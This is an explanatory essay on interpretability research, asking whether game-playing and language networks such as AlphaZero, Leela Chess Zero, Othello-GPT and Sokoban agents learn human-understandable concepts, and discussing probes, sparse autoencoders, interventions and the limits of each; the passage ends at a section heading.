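# Do learned systems converge on human-understandable concepts across domains?

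## What does it mean for learned systems to share human concepts?

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess only from games against itself, and with the help of a search procedure it came to play better than any person. Yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its neural network, from simple facts about material to the threat of checkmate.

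Researchers had earlier found human concepts in other networks, including units in image classifiers that respond to snow or mountain tops, and grammatical information in language models. But those networks learned from pictures and sentences that people had made, and the classifiers had to sort pictures into categories that people had chosen, so the human concepts may have come from the training data. Those networks also didn't outperform people, and their relative simplicity may have made them easier to interpret. Neither explanation applies to AlphaZero, which is why *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) treats it as an ideal independent test.

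Whether learned systems share human concepts matters for overseeing AI. An explanation in human terms is faithful to a system's decision only if the system computes in something like those terms. Otherwise, the explanation may sound plausible but describes a different process. If AlphaZero is typical, people have some hope of checking the reasoning of systems more capable than themselves.

### Networks, probes and interventions

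A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple operation, such as replacing negative values with zero. In AlphaZero, the input describes the chessboard, the main body of the network has twenty layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers. The network then outputs an estimate of how the game will turn out and a probability for every possible move. The numbers a network computes for an input are called activations, and together they form its representation of that input. Nobody assigns the activations a meaning. They change as training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

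The usual tool for finding meaning in them is the linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that predicts a concept:

ĉ = w · a + b

Here *a* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is the list of the probe's weights, *b* is a constant, and *ĉ* is the predicted value of the concept, for example how mobile White's pieces are. (For yes-or-no concepts, a further function converts the sum into a probability.) McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new positions. They kept the probes weak by using a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero, because a flexible probe might compute a concept that the network itself doesn't represent. As a control, they also trained probes to predict random numbers, which gives a null baseline, the score a method produces when there is no relationship to find.

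A concept that a probe can read in this way is decodable. Decodability depends on how information is represented. The description of the board already contains every fact about a chess position, so processing can't add information, but a network can put a fact that was scattered over the board into a form from which a simple sum recovers it. McGrath and colleagues therefore also ran their probes on the raw input and looked for concepts that were easier to predict from the activations than from the board.

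Probes have one built-in limit, which is that the researcher must name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder works from the other end. It is a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as a combination of a few features, where a feature is a direction or unit in the activations that responds to one identifiable thing. The features come from a large dictionary that the autoencoder learns for itself, usually with several times as many entries as there are activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once:

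loss = |a − â|² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|

In this formula, *â* is the reconstruction, *fᵢ* is the strength of feature *i*, and *λ* sets how strongly the use of features is penalised. Researchers extract features since single activations often respond to several unrelated things, possibly because networks represent more concepts than they have activations. A person or another program afterwards names each feature by inspecting the inputs that excite it most. The name can be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, also warns that many extracted features may play no part in the network's behaviour.

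To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers change its activations and observe the output. They can erase the concept by removing the component of the activations along the probe's direction, strengthen or weaken it by adding a multiple of that direction (known as steering), or copy the relevant activations from one input into the processing of another. If the output then changes as expected for that concept, the network uses it. An unchanged output doesn't rule this out, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. A large change to the activations can also put them in a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the output may then be meaningless.

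### Three definitions of a concept

The literature has at least three answers to what counts as a concept. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to an input. For example, the bishop pair is the function that gives 1 if the player still has both the light-squared and the dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. This definition is precise enough that a computer can calculate a concept for a hundred thousand positions and compare the results with a probe's output. But it also includes almost any property of a position, even whether the number of pieces on the board is odd or even, which no player has any use for. In practice, the researchers relied on human judgement to select concepts, since they took their list from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 functions of their own.

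Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, require more of a concept. They define it as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps to solve some task and contains nothing irrelevant. Someone who has grasped what a beak is, for example, can use that knowledge to identify birds. They test a concept by teaching it to another agent, human or machine, and checking whether that agent then does better. Whether the number of pieces is odd or even would presumably fail this test. However, the definition admits concepts that no person has yet thought of, which are the ones Schut and colleagues were looking for. They picture human and machine knowledge as two overlapping regions, criticize most research for looking only at the overlap, and report teaching some of AlphaZero's own concepts to grandmasters.

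In their survey, Barez and colleagues define a concept without reference to teaching, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. For example, "financial institution" is a concept because it stays the same across the many sentences in which the word "bank" has that meaning. A concept in this sense "need not admit a natural human description", so whether people can understand it is a separate, empirical question.

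This last definition suits a question about whether machine concepts are human ones because it leaves the answer open. If every concept were by definition a function that people had written down, a search for concepts could only find human ones. The broader definition lets us distinguish human-understandable concepts, which people already have or can learn well enough to apply to new cases, from machine-specific concepts, which a network uses and which have no established human counterpart. The two groups overlap, since people can learn some machine-specific concepts. The narrower definitions remain useful as tests, because a probe needs a concept defined as a function of the input, and transfer is good evidence that a person has understood something.

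### Five claims

"AlphaZero has human chess concepts" can stand for several claims, and evidence for a weak one easily passes for evidence of a stronger one. Take the concept of a threat:

1. **A human concept is decodable.** A probe can tell from a chess network's activations whether the opponent threatens checkmate.
2. **The network uses it.** When researchers alter the activations that carry threats, the network chooses different moves, and different in the expected way.
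3. **Other networks in the same domain have it.** (A domain is a field of inputs and tasks, such as chess, photographs or English text.) A chess network with another design also represents threats.
4. **It, or something like it, recurs in other domains.** A network trained on English text has a concept of threat too, or at any rate has the concepts that readers of English use.
5. **Human concepts account for most of what the network does.** Threats, king safety, material and the rest of the chess textbook are together enough to explain nearly all of the network's choices.

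A probe may decode a concept from a network's activations even if no later layer uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from its correlates, and that chess makes the problem worse because its concepts are interdependent. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, one cannot remove the possibility of capturing the queen without also putting the king in check.

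Evidence that a network uses a concept therefore has to come from interventions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learns in the same way as AlphaZero. They calculated the direction in the activations that governs how strongly the network favours moves that reduce the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The share of chess puzzles that the network solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, a clearly larger gain than random directions produced. A chess player would predict this, because the solution to a puzzle is often a sacrifice that a cautious player would avoid. Because the direction came from the network's outputs and not from a probe for threats, the result shows only that the choice of move depends on something that tracks threats. It does not show whether Leela works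 out threats in the way that Stockfish's code does.

Showing that one network uses a concept doesn't show that others do, since a network's solution may be an accident of its design, its data or its random starting weights. Even AlphaZero, retrained from a different random start, sometimes settles on a different reply to the same opening. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, extracted features from a version of Leela whose architecture differs from AlphaZero's. One feature marks squares where a pawn can capture an enemy piece. When it was active, such a capture was available 97% of the time (its precision), and it was active for 87% of such captures (its recall). For a feature that marks an enemy queen's threat of immediate checkmate, the figures were only 67% and 10%. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to the network's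 splitting one human concept among several narrower features, which is plausible but also means that the match with the human concept is loose. Leela also shares AlphaZero's training method, so Chess-GPT is a more independent case. It was trained only on the written moves of games, and Adam Karvonen found that it represents and uses the state of the board.

Chess networks may agree because of the game itself, so their agreement might not extend to other domains. They all face the same board, rules and goal, and perhaps any strong player must keep track of threats. Researchers also had an unusual advantage because they could probe the networks using code that engine programmers had already written to define the game's concepts. Few other fields have such definitions, so researchers might fail to find human concepts there even if the systems have learned them.

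Finding human concepts in a network does not show how much of its performance they explain, because it might contain every idea in the textbook and still owe most of its strength to something else. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this may be true of a chess network with 270 million weights. Probes detected concepts such as knight outposts and control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but typically with only 50–65% in the deep ones, where guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question would score 50%. The paper concludes that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations", but the drop in accuracy is not enough to show this. McGrath and colleagues saw similar drops for some concepts in AlphaZero and pointed out that a network may use a concept in an intermediate step and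 then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot read. A more direct test is to predict the network's output from human concepts alone and measure how much is left unexplained, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning.

A concept that a network uses may still have little effect on its final output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's intermediate layers favour the right move but its final output does not. The activations contained signs of looking ahead to the winning continuation, and interfering with them made the right move less likely, so the network was using them. The last layers still overrode them. A preference for safe play seems to have prevailed, since steering against it recovered 71.7% of the solutions. That preference is also easy to describe in human terms, so the case does not show that Leela relies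 on alien concepts. But someone who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

### Two senses of recurrence

The claim about other domains is ambiguous, and so is the question of whether learned systems converge on human-understandable concepts. Convergence is the tendency of systems with different starting points, designs or data to arrive at the same concepts. By convergence across domains, people may mean that networks in each new domain learn that domain's human concepts. A chess network has the bishop pair, an image network has snow, and a language model has grammar, but the three need not have anything in common. This is the natural reading of McGrath and colleagues' claim that if human concepts turn up in AlphaZero, "it is likely we will find them elsewhere".

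The other meaning is that the same concept, such as a threat or an object, recurs in networks from different domains. This is much harder to establish, partly because it is unclear what would count as the same concept. If a concept is a function of chess positions, it has no value for an English sentence, so a chess network and a language model cannot share the concept of a threat. The definition of a concept as a reusable unit of information allows them to share it, but gives no way to test whether they do.

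The closest distinction in the survey by Barez and colleagues is between weak and strong universality in networks trained separately on similar tasks. Weak universality means that the networks learn the same algorithms or patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently, while strong universality means that their representations converge on a shared form. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in patterns that recur across models, tasks and scales. They find much less support for the strong version, because the evidence for it relies mainly on similarity measures that recent studies have found to be fragile. Neither version requires the networks to share human concepts, so two networks could match each other completely without sharing anything a person would recognise.

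## What was found inside AlphaZero?

McGrath and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind or Google, investigated what AlphaZero had learned about chess, when in training it had learned it, and which layers of the network encoded it. Co-author Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, studied the program's games while the others analyzed its activations. Later studies of game-playing networks have reused the team's methods and list of concepts.

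### Self-play, the network and the search

AlphaZero starts with random weights and the rules of chess, and it produces its own training data. For each position in a game against itself, the network outputs a probability *p* for every move and an expected result *v*, which runs from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then tries out continuations. It begins with the moves to which the network gives high probabilities, uses the network again to evaluate the positions they lead to, and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. This yields a new and usually better probability *π* for every move, and AlphaZero plays accordingly. After the game has ended with result *z*, training adjusts the weights to reduce

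loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p

where the sum runs over all moves. The loss falls when the network predicts the result more accurately and when its move probabilities come closer to those of the search. (The full formula also discourages large weights.) Each of the million training steps used 4,096 positions out of the latest million, and after every 1,000 steps the updated network took over the playing. Nothing in this loop rewards the network for playing or calculating like a person.

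The main body of the network keeps 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, which makes the 16,384 activations per layer. Each layer adds its own result to what it receives:

a(d+1) = a(d) + f(a(d))

Here *a(d)* stands for the activations after layer *d*, and *f* for the calculation in the next layer. Information from an early layer can therefore reach the last layer unchanged unless a later layer cancels it. The network computes both the move probabilities and the expected result from the last layer's activations.

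McGrath and colleagues examined the network alone, although AlphaZero owes its superhuman play to the combination of network and search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, measured the difference in a tournament between chess programs:

| What AlphaZero used | Tournament rating (Elo) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
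| Expected result only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| Network with 400 search simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |

A gap of 478 Elo points means the weaker player can expect to score about 6% of the available game points. So the probed component plays much worse than AlphaZero as a whole, and probing the network can't show whether the conclusions of a long search also correspond to anything in human chess. Still, the search depends heavily on the network's evaluations. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's original report, AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

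### Concepts, probes and scores

Some of the concepts came from the code that Stockfish 8 uses to evaluate a position. It has functions for material (the total value of the pieces), imbalance (a correction for particular combinations of pieces), mobility, king safety, threats and space, and a total score that combines such terms. The researchers chose this old version so that readers could compare their results with a book on AlphaZero's play by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan. Their own 116 functions describe specific patterns on the board, such as whether the player to move is in check, can capture the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king (moving the pawn would expose the king to attack).

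For the positions, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, an archive of human games, and discarded duplicate positions. They balanced the data for yes-or-no concepts so that half of the positions had the concept. Then they fitted a separate probe for every concept, at every layer, in a series of copies of the network saved during training, by minimising

Σ(ĉ − c)² + λ · Σ|wᵢ|

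where *c* is the value that the concept's function gives for a position, *ĉ* is the probe's prediction, and *wᵢ* are the probe's weights. The second sum is the penalty that keeps the probes weak, and a larger *λ* leaves fewer activations in play. The researchers chose *λ* by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on positions left out of the fitting.

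They scored each probe on about 30,000 fresh positions. For numerical concepts, the score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect probe scores 1. At an r² of 0.75, the squared errors are a quarter of those from guessing the average, so a typical error is half as large.

For yes-or-no concepts, the score is 2 × accuracy − 1. Suppose a probe for the bishop pair classifies 90% of positions correctly. Half of the positions contain the pair, so a coin toss would be right 50% of the time and score 0, while the probe scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. The two kinds of score aren't interchangeable, because 0.75 on this scale means being right 87.5% of the time.

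McGrath and colleagues probed the untrained network as a second baseline, alongside the raw input. Its random weights combine the input in thousands of ways, some of which could help a probe by chance. For many concepts, probes scored low on both baselines, so the later rise in scores must come from training. The probes for random numbers scored zero everywhere. No probe could predict random values for positions it hasn't seen, so this control mainly confirms that nothing leaked from the training positions into the test.

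*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of six language models, shows that a probe's accuracy can mislead without a suitable baseline. A flexible probe included an object's colour in its top ten predictions 82–88% of the time, but it scored 88–99% on a control task with random answers.

### When and where the concepts appear

McGrath and colleagues present the scores in what they call what–when–where plots. Each plot shows the score for one concept at every layer and at successive stages of training. In many plots, the score stays low until about step 32,000. After that, it climbs steeply through the first layers and levels off around layer 10. For Stockfish's total score, the probe was most accurate at layer 10 after a million training steps. The researchers found a similar pattern when they trained AlphaZero again from different random weights.

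Whether the opponent could give checkmate on the next move becomes easier to predict all the way through the network, which suggests that later layers continue to work out the consequences of the opponent's moves. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* notes that the bishop pair shows up most clearly very late in training and in the middle to late layers. Some pawn concepts could not be decoded at any layer or stage of training.

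Stockfish's material score becomes harder to predict from the network's later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The stronger network must still rely on material, though, because material remains a strong guide to its expected result. That result depends only on the last layer, so the last layer must reflect material in some form. Material may be combined there with other considerations in a way that a linear probe can't separate.

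The score for threats also rises and then falls as AlphaZero gets stronger, possibly because Stockfish's function is only a crude version of what a chess player means by a threat. A network that judged threats better than the function does would then score worse, even if its concept were closer to the human one.

The largest errors for Stockfish's total score support this suspicion. McGrath and colleagues looked at the worst 0.05% of predictions, about fifteen positions in a test set of 30,000. In twelve of them the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all twelve White could capture the black queen. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the queen as if it were safe, because separate code searches through sequences of captures before the program relies on the evaluation. AlphaZero's search has no such step and may stop halfway through an exchange, so it would help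 for its network to account for the capture. McGrath and colleagues offer this explanation only as a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern well. It also illustrates how two programs can divide the work between evaluation and search differently, so that a concept from one has no exact counterpart in the other.

### From concepts to the network's evaluation

To connect the concepts with the network's output, McGrath and colleagues set the activations aside and predicted the expected result from human concepts alone:

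v̂ = tanh(w · c + b)

Here *c* is a list of concept values for the position, and tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The fitted weights *w* indicate how much each concept contributes to the prediction.

In one version, the list held only the differences between the two sides' counts of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the weights were close to the values beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In another version, the list held six of Stockfish's broader concepts, rescaled to make their weights comparable. This analysis covered three training runs. At the start, no weight differed significantly from zero. The weights for material and space became significant by step 2,000, but those for king safety, threats and mobility did so only after step 8,000. The weights for these last three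 concepts grew substantially from about step 32,000, when the concepts' probe scores also rose.

Imbalance received a small weight at step 32,000, but that weight soon fell back to almost nothing. Probes could still decode imbalance from the early layers but not from the last one. The network therefore probably represents imbalance without using it directly in the evaluation.

Kramnik found a similar order by watching games. The researchers had copies of the network from steps 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 play each other, with 100 games between each consecutive pair, and he assessed the games before seeing the other results. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the copy from step 16,000, which in his view evaluated material only crudely. Against the copy from step 64,000, it lost 79 games, drew 20 and won one. Kramnik attributed this difference mainly to king safety,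 because the step 32,000 copy underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own. By step 128,000, he thought, the network was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

This agreement makes it more credible that the probes track something relevant to play, but it does not show that the network calculates its evaluation from these concepts. A queen is worth about nine pawns in the sense that an extra queen wins far more games than an extra pawn. Any program that predicts results accurately will therefore seem to assign queens a high value, however it makes the prediction. The weights show that AlphaZero's evaluations agree with human judgments about what wins, but the two could be reached in different ways.

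### Did AlphaZero retrace the history of chess?

If there were one natural way to learn chess, AlphaZero's development might resemble that of human players over the centuries. McGrath and colleagues tested this by comparing its opening moves during training with recorded human games. They measured how varied White's first moves were by their entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The entropy of White's first move is 0 bits if White always makes the same move and 4.32 bits if all twenty legal moves are equally likely. AlphaZero started at 4.32 bits and averaged 2.86 bits after a million training steps, about as varied as an even choice among seven moves. Human openings became more varied over time. From 1400 to 1800 the entropy was 0.33 bits, because almost everyone began by advancing the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play.

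The paper doesn't settle what explains the contrast. It could reflect a real difference between people and neural networks, but the human archive mostly contains games by relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. The comparison is also between a population of human players and a single program.

The network's opening repertoire formed quickly, between about steps 25,000 and 60,000, soon after material had become important to it and while mobility was becoming more important. For example, the combined probability of four popular replies to the advance of the king's pawn rose from 20%, their share if all twenty replies are equally likely, to 80%. But different training runs did not always settle on the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black's two main replies on the third move are a pawn move and the Berlin defence, which many experts consider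 equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin defence probabilities of 93% and 89%, while in the other two it gave it only 6% and 8% and strongly favoured the pawn move.

Systems with similar concepts can still play differently in some positions, even when they are copies of the same program. This limits how well someone could predict a system's choices from a list of its concepts, especially where several choices are about equally good.

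### How much do the probes prove?

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. They did not use an existing causal method because it required assuming a diagram of what influences what, and a wrong diagram could have misrepresented the network. Their results therefore leave open whether the network uses the concepts. Interventions on activations can test this without such a diagram, and Sandmann and colleagues later intervened in this way on Leela, using some of the same Stockfish concepts.

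Research on other chess networks illustrates why such tests matter. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) examined networks trained to continue sequences of chess moves. Probes could read the board position from these networks. The researchers constructed sequences that led the networks to choose illegal moves. If a network relied on the board that the probe read, these moves should have been legal on that board. For four versions of the network, only 37–48% of them were. The researchers concluded that the causal link between the decoded board and the choice of move is weak.

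Correlated concepts also remain a problem after all the controls. Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows that training made a concept easier to read, but the network may have learned a correlated concept instead. A successful probe also doesn't identify which direction in the activations the network uses. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions that distinguish three types of error in a medical language model. The directions differed in geometry but classified the errors almost equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy against 34.6% for a random control.

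The penalty on the probe's weights makes positive results more convincing but negative results less so. A network might encode pawn structure across many activations, or in a form that no weighted sum can recover, and the probes would miss it. Linear probes have missed some information about grammar. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes non-linear probes that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. AlphaZero may therefore still represent the pawn concepts that McGrath and colleagues failed to decode.

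Another reason for doubt is that the probes were fitted and tested on positions from human games, whereas AlphaZero learned from its own games. How people play affects which concepts occur together in those positions, so a probe could rely on these correlations without detecting the concept itself. There would be less reason for doubt if the probes also worked on positions unlike those in human games.

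Lomasov and colleagues tried something close to this with another chess network, trained on Stockfish's evaluations rather than through self-play. They fitted probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. With sparse probes, accuracy for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They take such drops as a sign that the network memorises patterns instead of learning concepts. However, sparse probes both fitted and tested on Chess960 did no better, at 72.5%, so the switch from ordinary chess to Chess960 may not have caused the drop. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, and there were only 40 Chess960 positions for each concept. The experiment is a reason to test AlphaZero's probes on unfamiliar positions, but it gives little basis for expecting them to fail.

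Finally, the researchers could find only the concepts on their list. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier study, argue that looking at machine knowledge through human knowledge limits what one can discover. McGrath and colleagues, aware of this, noted that most scores level off or fall halfway through the network, and inferred that their concepts mainly describe the earlier layers. The later layers might be choosing moves or computing something that isn't on the list.

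To find patterns beyond the listed concepts, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations as sums of a smaller number of recurring patterns. A person then inspects where on the board each pattern is active. Several patterns made sense in human terms, which is useful evidence because the method used no concept labels. But most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

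### Which of the five claims does the study reach?

The weakest claim is that human concepts can be decoded from AlphaZero's network, and the study firmly establishes this for many concepts, but not all. Decoding is more accurate from the trained network than from the raw input or the untrained network, which is hard to explain unless training made these concepts, or closely related ones, more accessible.

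The evidence that the network uses the concepts is indirect. The weights in the prediction of the expected result, their timing and Kramnik's observations are all consistent with it. But the researchers never changed the activations to see whether the moves or the evaluation would change too.

The repeated training runs show that the result doesn't depend on one set of starting weights, but not that networks of another design would learn the same concepts. Other researchers couldn't check AlphaZero because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, therefore probed for eight concepts in a version of Leela with the same twenty-layer design, and reported a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results. This confirms the finding, but in a network built and trained in the same way.

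"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" says that its result "broadens the range of systems" in which one should expect human-understandable concepts. That expectation is reasonable, since the result shows that, at least in chess, a network can learn such concepts without human training data. Applying it to other domains is still an extrapolation from one game. The strongest claim, that human concepts account for most of what the network does, goes beyond the evidence even for AlphaZero, and the paper describes its results as far from a complete understanding of the system.

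## Do other game-playing networks show the same?

AlphaZero's concepts might be specific to chess, or to one way of building and training a network. Researchers have since examined the internals of networks that play Hex, Go, Othello and Sokoban, as well as newer chess networks. Several of these studies go further than McGrath and colleagues did by testing whether a network uses a concept, not only whether a probe can detect it.

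### Hex: recognising a template and playing it

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on hexagonal cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between their own two edges of the board. There are no captures and no draws. Experienced players rely on templates, arrangements of pieces with known consequences. In a bridge, for example, two of a player's pieces share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player connects the pieces by filling the other.

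Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied nine such concepts in a program that had learned Hex by AlphaZero's method on a 9 × 9 board. They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. On the boards without the template, they scattered its pieces at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting pieces. As a control, they applied one fixed shuffle to the cells of every board and fitted probes to the result. The shuffle preserves all the information but destroys the geometry of Hex. The score, called selectivity, is

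selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on shuffled boards

Selectivity was high for most templates when they decided the game at once, and a little lower when they would matter only later.

Lovering and colleagues then tested the program's play. For each template, they built 100 boards on which the program wins if it makes the template's moves and loses if it doesn't. By the end of training, the program could win with every template that helps to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. It still played in them in a quarter of the tests, and the probes for this concept also scored lower. People learn to avoid dead cells because a move there is wasted, but the program's training rewards only the result, so it loses nothing by wasting a move when it is already winning. A strong player may therefore have little reason to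 learn a concept, even one that is correct and useful to people.

The program's play on these tests began to improve before the probes' results did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search discovers a template first and that the network learns it later, as it trains to imitate the search. The network also had to learn the shape of the board, since its input was a flat list of cells that didn't show which ones touch. About three quarters of the way through training, the cells with the most similar weights in the first layer were nearly always neighbours on the board.

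These results come close to showing that the network uses the templates, but Lovering and colleagues did not change any activations. They also point out that one general rule, "interrupt a chain that is about to win", could explain the network's success on all the tests of play.

### Go: predicting what commentators write

In Go, players place stones on the intersections of a grid and try to surround territory. They capture a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Some of the game's concepts are too vague to define in code, so Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, used written commentary instead. They collected 10,000 games that volunteers had reviewed for weaker players, and kept the 9,524 played on full-size boards, which had 458,182 comments. Their probes predicted from a network's activations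 whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. They chose the 30 most common terms, and 60 other words as a control.

One of the two networks studied had learned to imitate the moves in 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, was a superhuman program trained by self-play. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random position whose comment contains the word above a random position whose comment doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5.

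| Term | Meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | Attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ko | Repeated capture and recapture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Atari | Threat to capture on the next move | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | Empty space surrounded by one player's stones | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Cut | Move that separates two groups | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The modest scores probably reflect the comments more than the networks. Reviewers rarely mention an atari that everyone can see, and they often discuss things that never happened on the board. The average scores were 0.96 and 0.98 for four patterns that Tomlin and colleagues could define in code (cuts, eyes, ladders and walls).

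The scores of the two networks had a correlation of 0.97, although only one had learned by imitation. This may not show convergence, because both sets of probes were predicting the same comments, and a word that reviewers use loosely is hard to predict from any network. The probes also picked up more than Go concepts, since the control word "opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms. Still, the Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from an untrained copy.

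### Othello: a board the network never saw

Othello players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opposing discs they enclose. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no description of the board. According to *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), the network had eight layers, learned from 20 million games and predicted legal moves almost perfectly.

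Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes reached only 76–79% accuracy, while more flexible probes reached 88–98%. Neel Nanda and colleagues then replaced the black and white labels with "mine" and "yours", meaning the discs of the player to move and those of the opponent. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) recounts that linear probes with these labels exceeded 99% accuracy from the end of the fourth layer onwards. The network's coding is efficient because it predicts moves for both sides and the same rules apply to each. The coding is also easy for people to understand, but Li and colleagues had not looked for it. Their weaker result shows how easily a probe can miss a simple concept when the researchers' labels don't match the network's coding.

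Because a disc stays on its square once a player has placed it, a probe could score well without any sign that the network keeps track of flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) corrects for this by calculating a floor, the accuracy one could reach if no disc ever changed colour, and asking how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

share recovered = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

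The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" recovered 92%, so the activations do reflect the flips.

The network also uses this board to predict moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers flipped a disc in the activations, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. The evidence is weaker for the chess networks discussed earlier, whose illegal moves often didn't fit the board that a probe had read from them. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA-2, on Othello moves and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in very similar ways.

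However, Othello-GPT learned to make legal moves, not good ones. The board it represents is a human concept, but any system that predicts legal moves practically has to represent it. We can learn little from these experiments about whether networks share the ideas that people use to choose between legal moves.

### Sokoban: plans inside a network

Sokoban is a single-player puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no search procedure and no built-in model of what its moves would do. They suspected that it planned ahead anyway, and guessed that its plan might use two concepts for each square. One is the direction from which the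 player will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either can also be "never".

The network keeps 32 activations per square in each layer, so a probe that chooses among four directions and "never" needs only 160 weights. These small probes did far better than probes given the raw puzzle. When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network dropped routes that turned out to be blocked. Changing the activations that represent the plan made the network form and carry out a different one.

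*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network contains a plan that predicts the network's moves about 50 steps ahead. The network also walks in circles at the start of some levels, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Certain activations represent pushes in a particular direction, and the weights between them extend a path one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another route develop.

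People can easily follow this procedure, and nobody trained the networks on human solutions. But concepts like "the next box here will go left" describe what the network itself will do, while most of those found in AlphaZero, such as king safety, describe a position.

### Chess: look-ahead and the reasons for a move

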